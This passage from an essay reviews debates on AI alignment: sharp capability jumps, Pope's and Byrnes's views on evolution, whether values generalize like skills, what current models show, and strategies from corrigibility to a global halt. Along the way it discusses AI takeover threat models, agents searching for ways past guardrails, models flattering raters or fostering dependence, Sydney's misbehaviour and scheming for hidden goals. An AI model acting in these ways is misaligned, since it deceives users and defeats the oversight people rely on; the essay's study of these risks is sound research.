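| | The system's own learning | Limits on autonomy, guardrails, caps that also cover use | Methods that work only through gradient descent |
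| Are values easier to learn than skills? | Yes, to understand and to adopt | Training for good values | Methods meant for systems with bad values, such as neutrality about shutdown |
| | Only to understand | Predictors used as guardrails, redirecting a system to a concept it already has | Training for good values |
| Are today's models good evidence? | Yes | Methods that do well in experiments | Early caps, theory developed in advance |
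| | No | Early caps, theory developed in advance | Methods supported mainly by test results |
| Must values be exactly right? | Yes | Caps | Corrigibility, research by imperfect systems |
| | No | Corrigibility, research by imperfect systems, outside restrictions | Permanent caps |
| Who will cooperate? | Only willing companies | Methods that fit into ordinary training | Caps, expensive guardrails |
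| | Governments that enforce rules | Caps, compulsory guardrails | Plans that depend on staying ahead of rivals |

### A jump or a steady climb

If capabilities grow steadily, people can correct a system's values after each small gain. Byrnes thinks this would prevent sharp-left-turn problems if every AI kept roughly the same concepts, powers and ways of thinking as its human supervisors. He calls that assumption dubious, and he notes that alignment could still fail for other reasons.

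His condition is about the supervisors as well as the pace. Suppose each new generation of a system drifts 1 unit from the intended values, and supervisors then remove half of the accumulated drift. The drift never exceeds 2 units. If the supervisors fall behind and can remove only a tenth, it climbs towards 10 units, the same drift that ten generations of change would produce in one uncorrected jump. People can't stay comparable to a system that overtakes them, so a plan based on steady correction eventually needs aligned AI systems to do the supervising.

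Soares expects a sharp change partly because of what happened when humans appeared. Using machines, they quickly surpassed every other animal on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He knows the usual objections but chose not to argue the point further. One is that natural selection wasn't a very intelligent optimizer. Another is that culture was humans' whole advantage, and nothing inside an existing culture could gain a similar one.

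A commenter on *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* gave a reason to expect smoother progress. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the computing power needed for training grows as the 20th power of the desired accuracy, so halving a model's error takes about a million times as much computing power. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the commenter argued, a method that aligns one will probably align the next. The commenter made an exception for AI systems that improve themselves without people, and the argument could fail if such systems are built.

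Byrnes replied that scaling and learning are separate routes to greater capability. Language models have improved because people kept supplying more layers, more data and better training setups, whereas early humans progressed without anyone doing this for them. We therefore can't use a smooth trend in what people add to AI systems to predict when a system will start making open-ended progress by itself. Even if the change is gradual, he expects people to waste the time it gives them.

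William MacAskill, a philosopher who criticised the book, gives an estimate between these extremes. In a comment on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he guesses that once AI fully automates AI research, it will make three to five years' progress in one year. He gives a 10–20% chance to a much larger acceleration. If finding and correcting a failure took six months, people could make two corrections in that year, each after 1.5 to 2.5 years' worth of progress. Even a moderate acceleration would therefore make a plan that relies on small steps harder to carry out.

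### Whether AI training resembles evolution

Alignment training could still fail in a gradual transition if the new abilities came from a source that training doesn't affect. Human evolution is the standard example, but in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope (2023) argues that human abilities outpaced evolution for reasons that don't apply to AI.

To explain this, he supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, during which evolution makes one update. In most species, nearly all of this learning disappears when the animal dies, but human culture saved some of it. Even if only one part in 10,000 reached the next generation, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. On this account, progress could explode without a sudden improvement in human brains, because they had been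 learning all along and most of what they learned had been lost.

AI developers have no comparable gain left to make. They already put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of dividing it among millions of short-lived learners. They do train each new model from scratch, but with far more computing power than before. If each model uses ten times as much as the last, all the earlier ones combined used only a ninth as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse of their training would add little.

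Pope says a developer would have to do three strange things at once to repeat evolution's mistake: build an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it about a billion times as much optimization as the process that built it, and let it run unsupervised. He thinks such a strange design offers few lessons about AI safety.

He also denies that people's indifference to genetic fitness is an example of values failing after training. Each person learns from scratch, so ancient and modern humans are more like two training runs on different data than one trained system moved to a new environment. CoinRun is a cleaner example of the failure, because the same trained agent played both kinds of level.

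Pope still thinks AI could progress very fast, either by doing AI research or by improving its own training data. For the first route, he listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent capability advances, and didn't expect any of the advances to wreck any of the techniques. A new network design might upset the settings for reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, but ordinary engineering could fix that. He makes an exception for interpretability, because different designs may need different tools. He therefore ranks it lower than Soares does, although both worry that tools could go out of date.

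Most of the advances on his list were engineering improvements, such as better training settings and arithmetic that takes less compute. A change big enough to count as a transition could disrupt alignment techniques much more. Pope himself considers the second route riskier, because a model gets more of its values from its data than from its design, and a system that keeps rewriting its data could drift in odd directions. He thinks people can manage this risk too.

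Byrnes agrees with much of the criticism. He thinks a human genome is more like the code for a training program, and a human lifetime more like the training run, so he tells the story of Ev instead of the usual one about evolution. But he says Pope covers only the first part of the learning loop, how people produce and pass on ideas. He thinks an AI that does only that can keep up with human knowledge and add a little to it, while one that also selected ideas and built on them could go much further, without any bottleneck like the one in evolution. Byrnes also doesn't think the human jump was a single event. He expects Ev would be even more surprised if she returned after another 100,000 years.

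They also disagree about how much an AI would need new data. Pope expects an AI to have trouble entering a new field without gathering new data from it, which would slow the process and make it easier to watch. Byrnes thinks judgement matters more than the number of experiments, because some scientists make far more lasting progress per measurement than others. He often finds what he needs for his own neuroscience research in papers where other people published the data but analysed it badly.

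Pope makes a strong case against using human history to predict how suddenly AI will improve. His case is weaker against Byrnes, whose argument requires only a system that can judge its own ideas and keep the good ones. If such a system appears, methods that work only during training by gradient descent will be much less useful, and limiting what the system may do on its own will become somewhat more valuable.

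Researchers disagree about how badly evolution failed to align humans with reproductive success. As Byrnes summarises them, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace point out that humans haven't gone extinct, that most still want children, and that their descendants may fill the galaxy. But birth rates in most countries are well below the roughly 2.1 children per woman needed to keep the population steady, and people don't spend their life savings to become sperm donors. Evolution had no intentions against which to judge this result, but AI developers do, so the question of success has an answer in their case. The human example shows that skills can stop serving the criterion they were originally selected for, but it doesn't show how often this will happen in AI.

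### Understanding a value and acting on it

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Millidge (2024) disputes the direction of the gap, arguing that it is easier to judge outcomes than to bring them about. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Mathematicians have many results about how much harder it is to find a proof than to verify one, and he thinks values work similarly.

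He has other evidence too. Reward models are often a small component on top of a much larger network, and they work well without much effort. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about what people value, and they judge ethical questions about as well as people do. Children know what they want long before they are good at getting it. And a system that isn't sure whether something is good can assume it's bad, which usually does little harm, whereas being unsure how to do something is harder to get around.

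Millidge adds the caveat that a capable system may find a weaker reward model's mistakes if it optimizes directly against that model. He also says he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent that acts partly on learned habits instead of explicit plans.

The main reply is that a system can understand a value perfectly without being motivated to act on it. For example, a con artist may understand honesty better than most people and still lie.

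*Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* (2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire AI, explains why training might produce the understanding without the motivation. Almost any task rewards cleverness, even a badly designed one, but rewards for good values are much easier to get wrong. An AI with real empathy, given millions of calculus problems, might sometimes stop to wonder whether this was the best use of its time, and score slightly worse than an AI that didn't care. If human raters like flattery, an honest AI will score lower than a flattering one. So training may favour slightly wrong values even before the AI faces unfamiliar situations.

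The essay also considers what happens to mistakes after training. Suppose a model has picked up the false rule that calculations with logarithms nearly always give an answer starting with 2. It uses the rule to simulate a bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, and the model traces the error and drops the rule. Now suppose it has picked up both a wish to be nice and a wish to make people dependent on it. It may notice the conflict, but no simulation fails as a result. The model will resolve the conflict using whatever it currently values, and it might keep the wish to make people dependent. This extends Yudkowsky's argument about beliefs and goals, because the model keeps correcting its beliefs after gradient descent has stopped.

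Carlsmith takes a middle position. He accepts that a model can understand a value without caring about it, but he thinks early understanding makes caring more likely. Natural selection couldn't have made our ancestors want genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. Language models learn what honesty and helpfulness mean at the beginning of training, so later training can at least use those concepts to shape what the models want. The experiments in which good values spread from health conversations to programming fit this view, though they don't establish that the values would last through a transition.

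Millidge's evidence mostly concerns judgement, and it supports strategies that use judgement separately from motivation. If judgement generalizes well and motivation doesn't, developers should prefer a guardrail, meaning a predictor that can block dangerous actions, to an agent they hope will refuse to take them. His point about uncertainty also favors a guardrail, since it can block any action it can't assess. But his first caveat applies too, because an agent looking for a way past the guardrail is optimizing against its judgement.

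### What today's models can tell us

Today's chatbots behave fairly well on most ordinary tests, but Soares said in 2022 that results like these shouldn't reassure anyone. He wrote that chimps follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make an enhanced chimp any more likely to give up its hunger drive once it understands genetic fitness. By the same reasoning, a language model's good answers to moral questions show that it can answer them, but not that it would act morally if it became more capable.

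Soares also doesn't predict a helpful warning later. He thinks people have already seen most of the evidence that could have warned them in advance. Critics complain that this makes his view very hard to test. Soares answers that he is naming in advance the observations he won't treat as evidence, so that nobody can later accuse him of ignoring them. That is more honest than explaining them away afterwards, but it doesn't make his view any easier to test.

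Carlsmith raises a related complaint in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, behaved badly, people worried about alignment treated it as evidence that alignment is hard, but they didn't treat the absence of more such incidents as evidence that it is easy. He says they can learn from both observations or from neither.

Suppose you think two views are equally likely, a pessimistic one on which a new model has a 90% chance of behaving well in tests, and an optimistic one on which the chance is 95%. If the model behaves well, the probability of the pessimistic view falls from 50% to about 49%. If it behaves badly, that probability rises to about 67%. So it's reasonable for a bad result to count for much more than a good one. But good results must still count for something, and after 20 independent ones the probability of the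 pessimistic view would be down to about 25%.

Real results are much less independent than that, because developers train successive models in similar ways. And if pessimists also give good behaviour a 95% chance, because they expect trouble only later, then neither good nor bad behaviour favours either view, and those pessimists can't cite Sydney as evidence. Byrnes comes close to accepting this. He says that today's models can't settle the argument about systems that learn without limit, because these models haven't started to learn that way.

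Each side has given some idea of what might change its mind:

- A better technical theory of intelligence, or capability thresholds passed without a sharp left turn, might change Soares's mind, but he doesn't name the thresholds and only hopes he would recognise them. A superintelligence that never took the turn would convince him, but too late to be useful.
- Byrnes wants to know how a system came to run the full learning loop before he takes a firm view on whether its good motives would last.
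- Pope wants researchers to pick an alignment technique and a capability advance at random and measure whether the advance weakens the technique. Frequent serious damage would count against him.
- Carlsmith says the misbehaviour so far has mostly served goals that people can recognise, such as finishing the task or playing a character. A model that schemed for some strange long-term goal would worry him more, and he warns that one could appear soon.

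Systems have become much more capable since Soares wrote, but he named no thresholds, so nobody can say whether his condition has been met. Pope's test is the easiest to run. The experiments that trained values before skills are close to it, and their results were mixed.

Researchers who think we can learn little from today's models have to choose a strategy mostly by argument. That favours Wentworth's attempt to prove things about minds that don't exist yet, or a cap that prevents anyone from building them. Those who trust current evidence will put more weight on training methods that keep doing well.

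### How exact the values must be

Carlsmith's essay also replies to the book. He thinks the book's argument assumes, without saying so, that an AI's values must be exactly right. He agrees that a superintelligence pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could would leave a world with almost nothing that people value. But he doesn't think developers need to build a system like that, as long as the systems they do build refuse opportunities to seize power.

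The disagreement is partly about whether very capable systems become consistent maximizers, which assign a score to every possible outcome and always act to make their expected score as high as possible. Yudkowsky has argued that capable agents will tend to become consistent maximizers, because an agent with inconsistent preferences can accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Thornley's paperclip agent, for example, could have ended up with 7 paperclips instead of 8. If the tendency is strong, a more capable system might remove the gaps in its preferences that make it neutral about shutdown, or treat a rule against lying as an obstacle.

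Carlsmith isn't persuaded. An honest person may refuse to lie today even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies next week. This doesn't minimize their lies over time, but it needn't be inconsistent. The theorems don't mention time, so he thinks they allow an agent to care today about not lying today, and tomorrow about not lying tomorrow. Even if this puts the agent at a disadvantage, the disadvantage may be small. Among people, charm and energy seem to matter far more to success than being immune to clever sequences of bets.

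He takes a plainer version of the worry more seriously. Suppose you tell an AI to make you a lot of money over ten years without breaking the law. The law rules out some profitable plans, so as the AI searches for profit, it will keep finding plans that are barely legal and perhaps just as harmful. An absolute rule against breaking the law could make the AI too cautious to be useful, but a large enough profit could outweigh a weaker rule.

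Still, he thinks a rule can tolerate a somewhat wrong concept better than a goal can. An image classifier can recognise nearly every photograph of a cat even if its idea of a cat differs from ours, but if it is asked for the most cat-like image possible, that difference may ruin the result. Similarly, an AI might care about "schmonesty", which matches honesty in training but differs from it in some odd cases. The AI would be safe if none of the dangerous situations it met were among those cases. This point is fair for ordinary decisions but weaker for a system that searches through thousands of plans for one that its own rule permits, since that search would tend to find the odd cases.

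Carlsmith has another objection, which concerns outside restrictions. The standard argument for expecting AI takeover would apply even to an AI with perfect long-term values, because it too could do more good with more power. But the argument assumes that taking over is easy. If security and monitoring make it difficult, an AI with a mild wish for power and a stronger reluctance to seize it may never try. He applies this mainly to systems of intermediate capability, which he wants to use for alignment research. Carlsmith now works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, and in the essay he shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm at having to rely on strange motives in machines smarter than people.

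Soares's standard is also lower than his critics sometimes suggest. In 2022 he was willing to call an AGI safe if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thought it silly to demand provable guarantees. He recommended giving the first such systems limited goals, because aiming for human values as a whole would be too difficult. He is pessimistic because he doubts anyone could make a system pursue even a limited goal and then stop.

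Carlsmith thinks corrigibility can be a successful strategy by itself if it gets people safe help with the next problem. Byrnes wants AI to do more, and he thinks obedient systems would leave the larger problem unsolved even if they worked. Governments already fund research on dangerous viruses that he thinks carries far more risk than benefit, and an obedient AI would help them do it. An AI that talked them out of it would need better judgement than they have, so it couldn't just learn its values from human preferences. Its values would also have to stay good through endless rounds of learning with nobody to correct them.

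### Strategies that nobody would adopt

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that humanity wouldn't solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). This combines a prediction about technical difficulty with one about effort, and a strategy can fail for either reason. Soares rejects ELK on technical grounds, but he rejects Drexler's separate services partly because he expects someone else to build an undivided system first.

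MacAskill thinks the book's own proposal, a worldwide halt, has the second kind of problem. He calls it extremely unlikely, and says a badly designed halt could do harm by letting slower developers catch up before work resumed. He also thinks the proposal puts people off. He once tried to persuade a donor who could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety, but the donor took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI and thought that was stupid.

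MacAskill prefers "everything and the kitchen sink", a large collection of technical and political measures that each help a little. He puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, with his own estimate towards the low end. One commenter asked how a collection of small measures could add up to a delay of decades, or to an AGI that doesn't kill everyone. MacAskill asked in return how anyone could be so sure that the measures wouldn't.

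If ten measures each remove a tenth of the remaining risk, together they leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original risk. A halt that removed all of the risk would do equally well on average if it had about a 65% chance of happening. If each measure instead removes a hundredth of the remaining risk, together they leave about 90%, and the halt would need about a 10% chance.

The break-even points in this comparison are the same whether the starting risk of disaster is 5% or 95%, so two people can disagree widely about that risk and still rank the strategies alike. Their rankings depend on how well they think the measures work. The starting risk does affect whether a halt is worth its drawbacks, and in practice people who think disaster is nearly certain also tend to think the measures are weak. MacAskill says he doesn't know anyone who puts the risk at 10% and also thinks only a global halt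 could reduce it.

The ten measures may also share a weakness. If there's a 50% chance that a transition would defeat all of them at once, they leave about 67% of the risk instead of 35%, and the break-even chance for a halt falls to about 33%. A mix that included limits on computing power, outside guardrails and better training would be less likely to fail all at once than ten ways of training a chatbot.

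Opinions about what people will accept can be self-fulfilling, since a proposal nobody makes has no chance. According to *Book Review*, a 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, people who favour gradual measures think a moderate message keeps universities, companies and governments willing to listen. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful messages and might act on a blunt one. Neither group has much evidence for its view yet.

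MacAskill and MIRI agree on more than their argument suggests. MacAskill wants to slow the period in which AI accelerates its own development. He says he does not oppose government monitoring of computing power, because he thinks society should have more ways to intervene. Inspectors under MIRI's treaty would need that same monitoring first.
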